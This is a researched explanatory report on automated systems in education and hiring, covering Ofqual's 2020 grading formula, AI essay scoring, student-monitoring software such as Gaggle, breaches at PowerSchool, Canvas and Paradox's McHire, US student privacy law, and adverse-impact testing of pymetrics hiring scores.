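The formula simplifies to *P* = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*), which means that Ofqual started from the school's past results and adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse at 16 than their predecessors. The formula does not include the grades that teachers had proposed.

Suppose 25 students at a small school take history. In the past, 8% of its history students got the top grade, A*. Based on GCSE results, the expected share of A*s is 20% for this class and 15% for the earlier ones. Ofqual has GCSE results for 20 of the 25 students, or 80%, so its formula sets the share of A*s at 0.08 + 0.8 × (0.20 − 0.15) = 0.12, or three students. If the teachers had proposed six A*s, the top three in their ranking would keep them and the other three would drop to an A or lower. If 4% of earlier students failed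 and this class had similar GCSEs, the formula would give one fail to the student ranked last, whatever her teacher predicted. A final national adjustment could still move students near a grade boundary.

A school's past results are a poor predictor of grades in very small classes, so Ofqual used teachers' grades where a school had about five students or fewer in a subject, and combined them with predictions from past results for up to about 15 students. Private schools tend to have smaller classes, so they benefited more from teachers' generous grading. Their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points from the year before, compared with 2 points at comprehensives, the ordinary state secondary schools.

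When students received their results on August 13, 39% of A-level grades in England were lower than the teachers had proposed, nearly all of them by one grade. Many students lost university places, and critics accused Ofqual of penalizing poorer students. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that the adjustments were similar in size across social groups overall, but that Ofqual lowered better-off students' results more at the top grades and poorer students' results more at the lower grades. This analysis takes the teachers' grades as its starting point, so it can't show whether either set of grades was fair.

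On August 17, after protests, Ofqual abandoned the formula. Students received the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). About 38% of A-level entries got an A or A*, up from about 25% in 2019.

### Software that reads university applications

Virginia Tech received a record 57,622 first-year applications for fall 2025. Two people used to score each essay. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), one person and one AI model now score each essay on a 12-point scale, and a second person reads it only if the two scores differ by more than two points. The university's own researchers developed the model and tested it for accuracy and fairness, but the FAQs include no figures. The university says that the AI only confirms a human score and that people make every admissions decision.

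The model still affects applicants, because its score determines which essays a second person reads. Under the old system, a second person read every essay. Now, if the first reader underrates an unusual essay and the model gives it a similar score, nobody else reads it. The university expects the change to save at least 8,000 hours of reading and allow it to release decisions earlier without raising its fees.

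Caltech has a chatbot interview applicants on video about research projects they submit, and professors review the recordings, the Associated Press reported in Fortune (2025). Some colleges do not like to discuss their use of AI, so public statements probably understate how common it is. Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (January 2026) described admissions offices across the country using AI to read essays and transcripts. At the medical school of Hofstra University and Northwell Health in New York, an AI system does the first reading of about 5,000 applications a year, according to *AI will now read your medical school application*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges.

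Supporters argue that AI is more consistent than tired people. Researchers including Benjamin Lira used more than 300,000 anonymous applications to test whether software could make essay reading more reliable. Lira told the University of Colorado Boulder that admissions officers disagree with one another and read the first essay of the day differently from the last one before lunch. However, a model's mistaken preference affects every applicant, whereas a tired reader's mistake affects only a few.

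### Judging a student by the record of others

Under Ofqual's formula, a student with good reasons to expect an A* could not get one if nobody at her school had got one before and her class's GCSEs were no better than usual. Wisconsin's model also counted other people's results against a student, giving her a lower score if earlier students at her school had dropped out. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that decisions based on predictions about individuals share flaws that better technology can't easily fix, and that such systems should be considered illegitimate unless their developers can show how they avoid these flaws. One flaw is that an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision, which fits what happened in Wisconsin.

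Teachers' predictions can be biased too. Gándara and colleagues cite research by Seth Gershenson and Nicholas Papageorge, who used the same national survey of 2002 tenth graders and found that white teachers expected less of Black students than Black teachers did of the same students. The grades that replaced Ofqual's formula were also predictions. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) describes them as schools' best judgment of what students would have achieved. The jump in top grades suggests that many teachers were too generous, and a student with a strict teacher lost out to one with a lenient teacher at another school. Bias is easier to measure in a formula, because the formula applies the same rule to every record. Wisconsin could calculate its 42-point gap, but few schools know the equivalent figure for their teachers.

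This reply works better for early-warning labels than for exam grades, because a counselor can ignore a label after talking to the student. A student who thinks her teacher underestimates her can do better work. Under Ofqual's formula, better work could help her only by moving her above a classmate in the ranking.

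## Monitoring of students' messages and searches

Monitoring software scans what students write, search for and upload, and flags signs of self-harm, violence, bullying or sexual content. This creates new records about students, whereas early-warning systems use records that schools already keep. Monitoring software may run day and night for as long as a student attends the school, while proctoring software runs only during exams. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, cites an estimate that monitoring systems cover nearly half of American schoolchildren.

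### From a typed phrase to an alert

About 1,500 US school districts use software from the vendor Gaggle to track some 6 million students, according to a 2025 investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press. Gaggle scans school-issued laptops and tablets 24 hours a day. It also scans a student's school account when she logs in on her own computer at home.

The simplest way to find worrying content is to search for words on a list. Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle* gives "suicide", "bomb" and "gun" as examples of Gaggle's keywords, and the Knight Institute notes that districts can customize such lists. The same words can appear in a threat to kill someone and an essay about a murder, so a word list can't distinguish between them. Public records show that monitoring software has flagged students for opening *Romeo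 and Juliet* or the text of Genesis. A classifier, which learns from examples of worrying and harmless text, also takes the surrounding words into account. But it still uses only the text, which may not show that a poem about despair was written for homework.

When Gaggle's software flags something, it sends a screenshot to a company reviewer. If the reviewer thinks the matter could be serious, Gaggle alerts the school, calling if the danger seems imminent. In rare cases when nobody answers, the company may ask the police to check on the student.

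Other vendors leave out some of these steps. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 vendors. Twelve offered monitoring outside school at any hour, ten used AI to flag content, and only six had people who reviewed the flags. Four gave each student a "wellness" or "risk" score. Marketing pages are an imperfect guide to what vendors do. The study lists Gaggle among the companies without reviewers, which the reporters' account contradicts. GoGuardian sold human review as an optional extra for its monitoring tool, Beacon (GoGuardian, 2021).

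O'Daffer and colleagues also point out that students who have only a school laptop are probably monitored more heavily than those with their own computer. Poorer students may have no other device on which to type a private question.

Gaggle saves a screenshot of whatever set off each alert. It is unclear how long the company keeps these screenshots, which matters because one may show a diary entry that a student wrote in her bedroom.

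### Alerts in Lawrence, Kansas

The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, signed a $162,000 contract with Gaggle in 2023. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports on alert data that the Associated Press obtained through a public records request. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 from homework.

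About one in three alerts in Lawrence therefore pointed to something real, even though Gaggle's reviewers are supposed to remove obvious mistakes first. The figure does not show how many students in trouble the software missed. Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that student journalists found the software failed to detect their test messages about self-harm.

In Lawrence, Gaggle wrongly flagged pictures by students in a photography class as nudity and deleted them from the students' Google Drives, and administrators called the students in to explain. Students who had kept copies on their own devices could show that the flag was wrong, but the rest had lost both their work and the evidence. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

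Natasha Torkzaban said Gaggle also flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". A Washington Post story listed in the AI Incident Database reported that students at Lawrence High School ask each other, "Will this get Gaggled?"

### The Lawrence lawsuit

Nine current and former students sued the district in federal court in August 2025. They argue that scanning every student's files without suspicion violates the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. They also argue that the district violated the First Amendment by removing students' work and having access to student journalists' unpublished drafts. Administrators had agreed to exempt the journalists, but the students allege that the monitoring continued.

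The district replied that students have no reasonable expectation of privacy on platforms the school provides, and that any searches were justified, consensual or prompted by emergencies. Consent is the weakest of these arguments, since attendance is compulsory and students need the accounts for their schoolwork. The argument about expectations of privacy is stronger, because schoolchildren have weaker rights against their schools than adult students do, as the judge in the Cleveland State case noted. But he also gave great weight to the privacy of the home, where much of this monitoring takes place.

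The district also relies on the Children's Internet Protection Act, a federal law. O'Daffer and colleagues distinguish web filtering, which the law requires, from the more invasive practice of tracing flagged content to a named student.

Later in 2025 the district asked the court to dismiss much of the case because it had stopped using Gaggle. Smith reports that the district's filings did not mention its switch to ManagedMethods, a vendor that offers the same kind of monitoring. The superintendent said the change would save about $35,000 a year. In April 2026 Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled that changing vendors did not end the dispute, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests*. She let both constitutional claims continue against the district but removed the school board and two administrators from the case.

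Vratil also dismissed the claims of students who had graduated, because the district no longer monitors them. The case will have taken about 17 months to reach trial, so a student who sues in her last year of school can lose her claim before a court decides it.

Student journalists had asked for documents about the switch and waited months for meaningful answers. In June 2026 Vratil found that the district had not acted in good faith (Lawrence Journal-World, *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*, 2026). The superintendent had testified that the requests were unusually broad and that she was concerned about students' privacy. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the district must pay more than $113,000 in legal fees. A jury trial is scheduled for January 4, 2027, and the court has not yet decided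 whether the monitoring itself is constitutional.

### The Vancouver documents

Reporters from The Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked Vancouver Public Schools, in Washington State, what kind of content set off Gaggle's alerts. The district sent them links to screenshots without realizing that no password protected them. Anyone with the links could open almost 3,500 student documents, which still had the students' names on them. Students had written about depression, eating disorders and addiction, and one had asked a search engine, "Why does my boyfriend hit me?"

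Gaggle flagged more than 1,000 of the documents for suicide and nearly 800 for threats of violence. In one year, its alerts involved nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of the district's enrollment. At the Vancouver School of Arts and Academics, the share was about one in four, perhaps partly because students there do more creative writing. Bryn Foster, a sophomore, had to go to the principal's office because of a short story with a mildly violent scene.

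The district apologized for releasing the documents and said that it still needs Gaggle to protect students. Gaggle has since changed its system so that screenshots require a Gaggle login after 72 hours. Until then, the link still works without a login, because school staff may have to respond from their phones at night.

At least six of the students had potentially revealed to school officials that they were gay, transgender or struggling with their gender identity. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that a student's unsupportive family had learned of the student's sexuality or gender identity because of an alert about self-harm. Gaggle also alerted school officials to something another Durham student had confided in an assignment that a teacher had promised to keep confidential. The teacher had not known that the school was testing the software. Citron and Solove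 describe this kind of damage to trust. Most Durham staff surveyed had found Gaggle helpful, but the board voted in 2023 to stop using it.

In Owasso, Oklahoma, Zoe Reiland stopped looking up personal matters on her school laptop, including questions about her period, after she learned about Gaggle. The district refused her father's request to let her use her own computer instead. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, argues that school computers are not the place for unlimited self-exploration, because a school may be liable if a student makes a threat on one.

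### Arrests and involuntary hospitalization

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl at a Tennessee middle school was chatting through her school account with classmates who had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When a friend asked about her plans, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle's monitoring software flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. Her parents' lawsuit alleges that officers strip-searched her and kept her from her parents until the next day. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

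Tennessee had just passed a law that requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so the school had little discretion to treat the message as a joke. Patterson told the Associated Press that the school had not used Gaggle as intended and that he wished it had been "a teachable moment". But a vendor can't control what happens after an alert, because the school's decisions and the law determine that.

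Alerts can also lead to psychiatric detention. Officers in Polk County, Florida, told the school board that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years had led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations. Some of these may have prevented a suicide, but the total does not show how many were necessary. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, said that many children remember such examinations as traumatic.

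### Whether alerts save lives

Lawrence officials say Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. In the Seattle area, a middle school student, possibly a trafficking victim, deliberately wrote messages for the software to pick up, knowing that staff would read them. A counselor quoted in Route Fifty's *Computer programs monitor students' every word in the name of safety* (2024) received a false alarm about a child who had searched "how to die". She still values GoGuardian because other alerts let her intervene. Monitoring plausibly helps sometimes, but these accounts don't establish how often.

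Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects that the company designed the metrics itself. Counting a life as saved requires knowing that the student would otherwise have died, and most young people who write about suicide do not go on to kill themselves.

The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* describes a district in Neosho, Missouri, that averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted GoGuardian Beacon and then had none. If the expected number had stayed at two a year, a year without a suicide would occur about 14% of the time (*e*⁻² ≈ 0.14). Several such years in a row would be harder to explain by chance, but districts may buy the software after an unusually bad period, when numbers would tend to fall anyway.

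The most ambitious study is a 2025 preprint, *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*. It compares 65 counties where schools used Beacon continuously with 1,236 others, using a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (*B*₂ − *B*₁) − (*C*₂ − *C*₁)

*B* is the youth suicide rate in the Beacon counties and *C* is the rate in the others, where 1 means before adoption and 2 means after. Subtracting the change in the other counties removes trends that affected all the counties. The two groups had similar rates before the pandemic, but in 2021–22 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties.

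The method works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without Beacon. A county that bought Beacon might also have hired counselors or recovered differently from the pandemic. The effect is also surprisingly large, because a county's suicide rate includes young people whom Beacon does not monitor. If Beacon monitored half of a county's young people, it would have had to prevent about 53% of suicides in that half to lower the overall rate by 26.4%. According to the preprint, the results support only limited causal conclusions. In May 2025 GoGuardian promoted the result with a footnote beginning "We analyzed", which suggests that the company took part in the analysis.

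A 2023 study by RAND, an independent research institute, found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks from this monitoring. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote it, said that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention if a school has too few counselors to respond. Vancouver's three-year monitoring contract cost $328,036, about as much as one extra counselor, and no published study compares the two uses.

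### What students, parents and teachers report

In a survey cited in *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents' Social Media Activity* (Burke, Triplett and colleagues, 2024), nearly 90% of teachers said their school tracked students' activity on devices in 2021–22. According to O'Daffer and colleagues, earlier research shows that most parents, teachers and administrators support monitoring for risks of harm, while students are divided.

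In a survey by the American Civil Liberties Union, 22% of students worried that information from monitoring could reach the police, and 18% worried that monitoring could identify students seeking gender-affirming care, according to Education Week (2023). The students who reported these worries may be the ones monitoring could harm most.

A 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organization, found that 7% of students and 6% of teachers knew of a student whom immigration enforcement had contacted because of something a monitoring tool picked up, according to The Emancipator (2026). The share of students contacted may be lower than 7%, since many people at one school could know of the same case.

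### The chip bag in Baltimore County

Some schools also use software that looks for guns in security camera images. When the software flags an object, a reviewer looks at the picture, and the school and police receive an alert. On October 20, 2025, four Black football players were waiting for a ride outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, when a system made by Omnilert mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun. Police officers arrived with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched them.

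The students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on November 17, 2026. Their complaint, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), alleges that the software identified the bag as a gun with 90% confidence and that Omnilert's reviewers forwarded the image without noticing the mistake. Students hold snacks far more often than guns, so most alerts could be false even at that confidence level.

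Omnilert has said that its system "functioned as intended", according to Education Week's *Handcuffed for Eating Doritos* (2025). That claim is defensible if the system's purpose is only to flag possible guns for people to check. The students' lawyers say on the Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation* page that school and police officials canceled the alert, but that poor communication let the armed response go ahead. The students accuse Omnilert of negligence and the police of an unlawful stop and search. They want damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using such systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

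## Leaks, retention and reuse of applicant and student records

The Vancouver leak was possible because monitoring software had kept copies of what students wrote. The other tools also create records, such as interview recordings, exam videos and risk labels. A criminal may steal these records, or the company or agency that holds them may use them for a new purpose.

### Why the records pile up

One vendor usually stores the records of many clients. Suppose 100 school districts each run their own server, and each server has a 1% chance of a break-in every year. On average, one district a year loses its records. If all 100 move to a vendor with the same 1% chance, the average loss is the same, but a single break-in now affects every district. A large vendor can afford better security than a small district, but it is also a more attractive target.

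The number of records also depends on how long a company keeps them. An employer that receives 10,000 applications a year holds about 5,000 if it deletes each one after six months and 70,000 if it waits seven years. US federal rules require most private employers to keep application forms for a year, but much retention goes beyond what the law requires. An intruder who broke into the systems of the school software company Illuminate Education stole records of students from as many as ten years earlier, according to THE Journal's *Two More Districts, in California & Washington, Add 22K* (2022).

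Predictive models are another reason to keep old records. Wisconsin's dropout model was trained on records of students who had been in eighth grade up to nine years before the students it scored. A state could remove the names once it had matched each record to an outcome, but until then it has to be able to identify the students.

### The Paradox chatbot at McDonald's

Most McDonald's franchisees recruit through McHire, a website where a chatbot called Olivia collects applicants' contact details and the shifts they can work, then sends them to a personality test. A company called Paradox.ai makes the chatbot. On June 30, 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry told both companies that they had found a way into the applicants' records, which they describe in *Would you like an IDOR with that?*

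Carroll and Curry found a login link for Paradox's staff and entered "123456" as both username and password, which made them administrators of a test restaurant. They applied for a job there and saw that the site retrieved their application by an ID number, about 64,185,742. When they lowered the number, the site showed them another applicant's details, because it did not check whether their account was allowed to see that record. The details included a name, email address, phone number and home address, and a digital key that would have let them log in as the applicant and read the chat.

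The researchers could access about 64 million records. According to Computing's *McDonald's AI hiring bot exposed 64 million applicants' details*, Paradox says they viewed seven, five of which contained personal information. The 64 million figure comes from the ID number, so it counts records rather than people. Someone who applied three times could be counted three times, and two of the seven records contained nothing personal.

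Paradox told Wired that only the researchers had used the test account. If so, the known disclosure affected five people, and the researchers reported it at once. A thief with the same password could have copied everything with a short script. The password stopped working less than two hours after the report, and Paradox confirmed the next day that it had fixed the problem. The company called the lapse an isolated incident, but according to Krebs on Security (2025), security breaches involving its employees in Vietnam complicate that account.

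### PowerSchool

PowerSchool's student information system holds a school's main file on each child. In December 2024 an attacker copied those files from thousands of districts. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant Bain Capital's Motion* (2026) summarizes the plaintiffs' allegations in a later lawsuit. They allege that the attacker used the stolen login of an employee at Movate, a PowerSchool contractor. They also allege that intruders had been in the system since August, but that PowerSchool noticed only on December 28 and told its customers on January 7. According to the plaintiffs, the files covered about 50 million people and included Social Security numbers, addresses, medical and disability records, and information about child custody.

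Extortionists who claimed to have data on over 60 million students and 10 million teachers threatened to leak the data unless PowerSchool paid about $2.85 million in Bitcoin, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts' *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions* (2025). PowerSchool paid a ransom, but this did not ensure that the data were gone. FIPA's *School boards caught unprepared in mass student data breach* reports that school boards in Canada, including Toronto's, then received ransom demands of their own.

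Matthew Lane, a college student in Massachusetts, pleaded guilty to the PowerSchool extortion and received four years in prison in October 2025. Prosecutors had asked for seven, according to The Record's *PowerSchool hacker sentenced to 4 years in prison*. The judge also ordered him to pay about $14 million in restitution, roughly what the attack cost PowerSchool in identity theft monitoring and other expenses.

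The breach affected about 5.2 million Canadians. The privacy commissioners of Ontario and Alberta also faulted school boards for lacking adequate plans to respond to a breach. A board that gives its files to a vendor still needs to know what the vendor holds and whom to warn if those files leak.

In March 2026, Judge Roger Benitez let students and teachers continue with claims against Bain Capital, the investment firm that owns most of PowerSchool. They accuse Bain of weakening security by moving the work to cheaper contractors abroad. Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026) reports that he also let them pursue negligence claims against Movate. He has not decided whether either company was at fault.

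### Canvas and the California test records

The largest student breach of 2026 hit Canvas, a platform that schools and universities use for course materials and messages. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), which is investigating the breach, wrote that Canvas's owner, Instructure, had confirmed the theft of names, email addresses, student ID numbers and messages between students and teachers. A group called ShinyHunters claimed to have records on 275 million people. Instructure says Canvas has more than 30 million active users, so if the claim is right, most of the records belong to people who no longer use it or have more than one account. A Wisconsin breach listing also gives 275 million, according to the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026), but the listing may repeat the hackers' figure.

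Less than a week after Instructure said it had contained the breach, ShinyHunters put ransom messages on Canvas login pages, during final exams at many universities. Instructure paid the ransom and said the hackers had "returned" the data and supplied digital confirmation that it had been destroyed, but conceded that certainty is impossible when dealing with criminals, according to The Record's *Instructure pays ransom after Canvas incident as Congress announces investigation*.

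A smaller breach in California involved far more sensitive data. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the state's school tests, discovered on September 25 that an intruder had been copying files since May. *California warns all public school students of data stolen in contractor breach* (Greig, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the stolen files included students' home addresses, race, country of origin, type of disability and test results, and whether they qualified for a program for homeless children. The breach covers everyone enrolled in a California public school since 2023, and more than 5.7 million students were enrolled in the 2025 school year alone. It also covers students who left a California school as long ago as 2006 without a confirmed transfer to another, some of whom are now in their late thirties.

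The state says the files contained no Social Security numbers or passwords, according to IntelFusions' *Hackers stole data on millions of California students* (2026), so the data are of little use for opening a credit card. By October 20, ETS had found no sign that anyone had published the files. But if a student's disability is exposed, the student cannot change it the way they could replace a stolen card number.

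### Reuse without a break-in

High school students use PowerSchool's Naviance software to explore careers and plan for college. A Chicago student known in court as Q.J. sued PowerSchool, the city's school board and the analytics company Heap in 2023. Q.J. alleged that Heap's code, which ran inside Naviance, intercepted students' communications with the site without their consent.

In January 2026, the defendants agreed to pay $17.25 million to settle with people who used Naviance between August 18, 2021, and January 23, 2026. In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2026), the defendants deny any wrongdoing, and the deal needed the court's final approval. The judge had already dismissed the constitutional claims against PowerSchool and the school board, and had dismissed Heap from the case because his court had no jurisdiction over it. The surviving claims included wiretapping, breach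 of contract and violation of Illinois's student records law. The federal wiretap law helped the students because it allows damages of $10,000 a person without proof of financial loss.

Applicants' recordings can also become training data. Mercor, a company that uses AI to interview people and match them with work, confirmed that an intruder downloaded personal data from its systems in March 2026. Mercor (2026) says this involved sensitive information on "only a very limited subset" of nearly five million people. Lawsuits filed after the breach allege that Mercor also used interview recordings to train AI without adequate disclosure, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Mercor denies the allegations. The alleged training would be reuse rather than a leak, because the recordings would have stayed with the company that applicants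 gave them to.

Governments reuse records too. England's Department for Education keeps a National Pupil Database on more than 20 million current and former pupils, built from data that schools must submit. Researchers use it to study what helps children learn. In 2015 the department agreed to search it for up to 1,500 children a month on behalf of the Home Office, which enforces immigration law. Parents learned of this only later. A family that gave a school its address so that a child could attend had no reason to expect immigration officers to receive it.

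The department also runs a separate database of learners' qualifications, with records on up to 28 million people. From 2018 to 2020 it gave access to Trustopia, an employment screening company, which searched the database for about 22,000 people to check their ages. Trustopia's clients had gambling companies among their own customers. The ICO reprimanded the department in 2022 and said it would have fined a non-public body just over £10 million.

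### FERPA, COPPA and data minimization

The main US law on student records is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974. It requires schools and universities that receive federal education money to get written consent from a student's parents, or from the student once she turns 18 or enters college, before disclosing records that identify her. It applies only to people who have attended the institution, so it does not protect university applicants who never enroll.

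Vendors receive records through an exception for "school officials" with a legitimate educational interest. A company counts as a school official if it does work the school would otherwise give its own staff, if the school directly controls how it uses and maintains the records, and if it doesn't use them for other purposes or pass them on without permission. The exception is sensible because asking every parent before buying gradebook software would be impractical. Direct control depends mostly on contract wording, however, and a single district has little power over a vendor with thousands of customers. The vendor may also use records for its own purposes, including product development, once nobody can reasonably identify a student from them.

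FERPA is weakly enforced. The penalty is the loss of federal funding, which the government is not known to have ever imposed. The Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that students cannot sue under the law. FERPA also does not require schools to tell students about a breach, though state laws often do.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies directly to companies, but only when they collect data online from children under 13, so it did little for the high school students on Naviance. The Federal Trade Commission amended the COPPA rule in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. They now need a parent's separate consent before disclosing a child's data to others, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. They must also have a written security program and retention policy, and they may not keep a child's data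 indefinitely. Under older FTC guidance, which the amendments left in place, a school may consent on parents' behalf if the company uses the data only for education.

The new limit on retention is a form of data minimization, the rule that an organization should collect and keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. The GDPR applies this rule to everyone's data. In the Skellefteå attendance case, the Swedish authority found that scanning students' faces was more intrusive than taking attendance required. The United States has no general federal equivalent, though regulators sometimes impose the rule on a company after a breach. In December 2025 the FTC proposed an order that would require Illuminate to delete student data it no longer needs.

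Minimization limits the damage when security fails, because deleted records can't be stolen. If ETS had no continuing use for the files on students who left in 2006, deleting them would have protected those people with almost no downside. In other cases, deletion can harm the people the records describe. A student accused of cheating may need the exam recording to clear her name, and a rejected applicant who sues needs the employer's records. Keeping records for a fixed period that covers appeals and lawsuits, then deleting them, would balance these risks better than keeping everything.

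### Whether a leak is an injury

The concrete-injury rule also applies to people who sue for damages in a US federal court after a leak. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose misleading reports the credit bureau had sent out could claim damages for those reports. It compared the other files to an insulting letter left in a desk drawer. The people in those files argued that the bureau might have sent their reports later. The Court answered that a risk of future harm can justify an order to prevent it, but not damages, unless the harm happens or the risk itself causes some other injury.

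On this reasoning, nearly all the applicants in the Paradox case would probably lose. Their records were left exposed, but as far as anyone knows only five were read. In the PowerSchool case, a criminal had taken the files and threatened to publish them. Judge Benitez held that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged an injury, which is enough for the case to continue, though they will have to support it with evidence later.

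Courts disagree about cases between these two. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia let a former employee sue after a ransomware gang published her data, without requiring that anyone had used it. In *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan* (2023), the appeals court in New York went further and accepted that exposing a former employee's Social Security number to an intruder resembled the old legal wrong of publicizing private facts. Other judges have relied on actual misuse. Mealey's *Judge Denies Dismissal For Lack Of Standing In Stolen PII Data Breach* (2026) describes a Texas case that continued because some plaintiffs alleged identity theft.

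Requiring plaintiffs to show that their leaked data was misused keeps courts from awarding money to millions of people who may never lose anything. The rule also reflects how hard it is to prove which breach caused a loss, since many people's data has leaked several times. But each new breach makes this harder to prove, so the rule protects careless companies more as breaches become more common. It also assumes that financial loss is the main harm. If someone learns about a student's disability or custody arrangements from a stolen file, the disclosure is itself the harm, as Citron and Solove argue of privacy violations generally.

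The rule is particularly hard on children. An eight-year-old whose Social Security number was in the PowerSchool files will probably not apply for credit until about 2034. If she then finds debts in her name, she will have to show that the thief got the number from PowerSchool.

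## Measuring discrimination, and the sensitive data this requires

Deleting old records protects people when a vendor's security fails. But an employer that keeps no data on applicants' race can't find out whether its software rejects Black applicants more often than white ones. An applicant can't find out either, because a rejection email doesn't show how the software treated other applicants. To detect this kind of discrimination, someone has to know which group each applicant belongs to and compare the groups' rejection rates.

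### The four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get through a stage of hiring. The impact ratio compares that rate, *s*, with the rate of the most selected group, *t*:

impact ratio = *s* / *t*

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other US agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a warning sign. Chance alone can produce a low ratio when few people apply, so investigators also test whether the gap is statistically significant:

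*z* = (*t* − *s*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n* + 1/*m*))

Here *n* and *m* are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and *p* is the selection rate of both groups combined. If the procedure treated the groups alike, a gap with a *z* of 1.96 or more in either direction would appear about 5% of the time. A procedure has adverse impact when the ratio is below 0.8 and *z* is at least 1.96.

Suppose software recommends 120 of 200 white applicants (60%) and 22 of 50 Black applicants (44%). The impact ratio is 0.73 and *z* is 2.04, so the software has adverse impact. An employer with the same selection rates but half as many applicants in each group would get a *z* of only 1.44, which is not statistically significant.

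The ratio of pass rates can also hide a large difference in rejections. A tool that passes 98% of one group and 90% of another has a ratio of 0.92, although it rejects the second group five times as often.

### How pymetrics turned games into scores

The largest independent test of these measures on working hiring software concerns pymetrics, a vendor whose software judged applicants by how they played online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Under their agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

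An employer sent its applicants to the pymetrics website, where they played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust, altruism and planning ability. The software recorded many details of how each person played.

To build a model for a job, pymetrics had at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role play the same games. It then trained the model to tell these employees apart from random people in its database. A high score therefore showed that an applicant played like current employees, but not that she would do the job well, because the training did not distinguish employees who were good at the job from those who weren't. Eightfold's match score raises a similar problem when the software learns from recruiters' past choices.

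The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. Most employers saw "recommend" for scores above 0.5 and "do not recommend" for lower ones, while some saw three colors or five tiers instead. On average the software declined to recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers count these as rejections because a position received 2,404 applications on average and no recruiter could review them all. They don't know what each employer did with the recommendations.

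pymetrics stored each person's game results and used them again if she applied for another job on its platform within 330 days. This saved her from playing the games again, but it also meant that she couldn't retake them. If she had a fever when she played on March 1, the results would count against her until late January, including at employers she had not yet thought of applying to. Some employers even shared a model. The researchers found 42 models that served more than one company, and an applicant to two companies with the same model received the same score from both.

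### Adverse impact by position

Across all positions combined, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. With more than 150,000 applications from Black applicants, chance can't explain the gap (*z* would be about 41). But the impact ratio is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, so the gap is too small to count as adverse impact under the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reached the same result from pooled data.

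Pooling results across jobs can hide discrimination. If software recommends 40 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white applicants for one job, and the reverse for another, it recommends half of each group overall, so the ratio of their recommendation rates is 1. But for each job, one group's rate is only 0.67 times the other's. Bommasani and colleagues argue that US guidelines were meant for judging each job separately, so they recalculated the ratios for each job.

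| Group | Recommended overall | Ratio to the white rate | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

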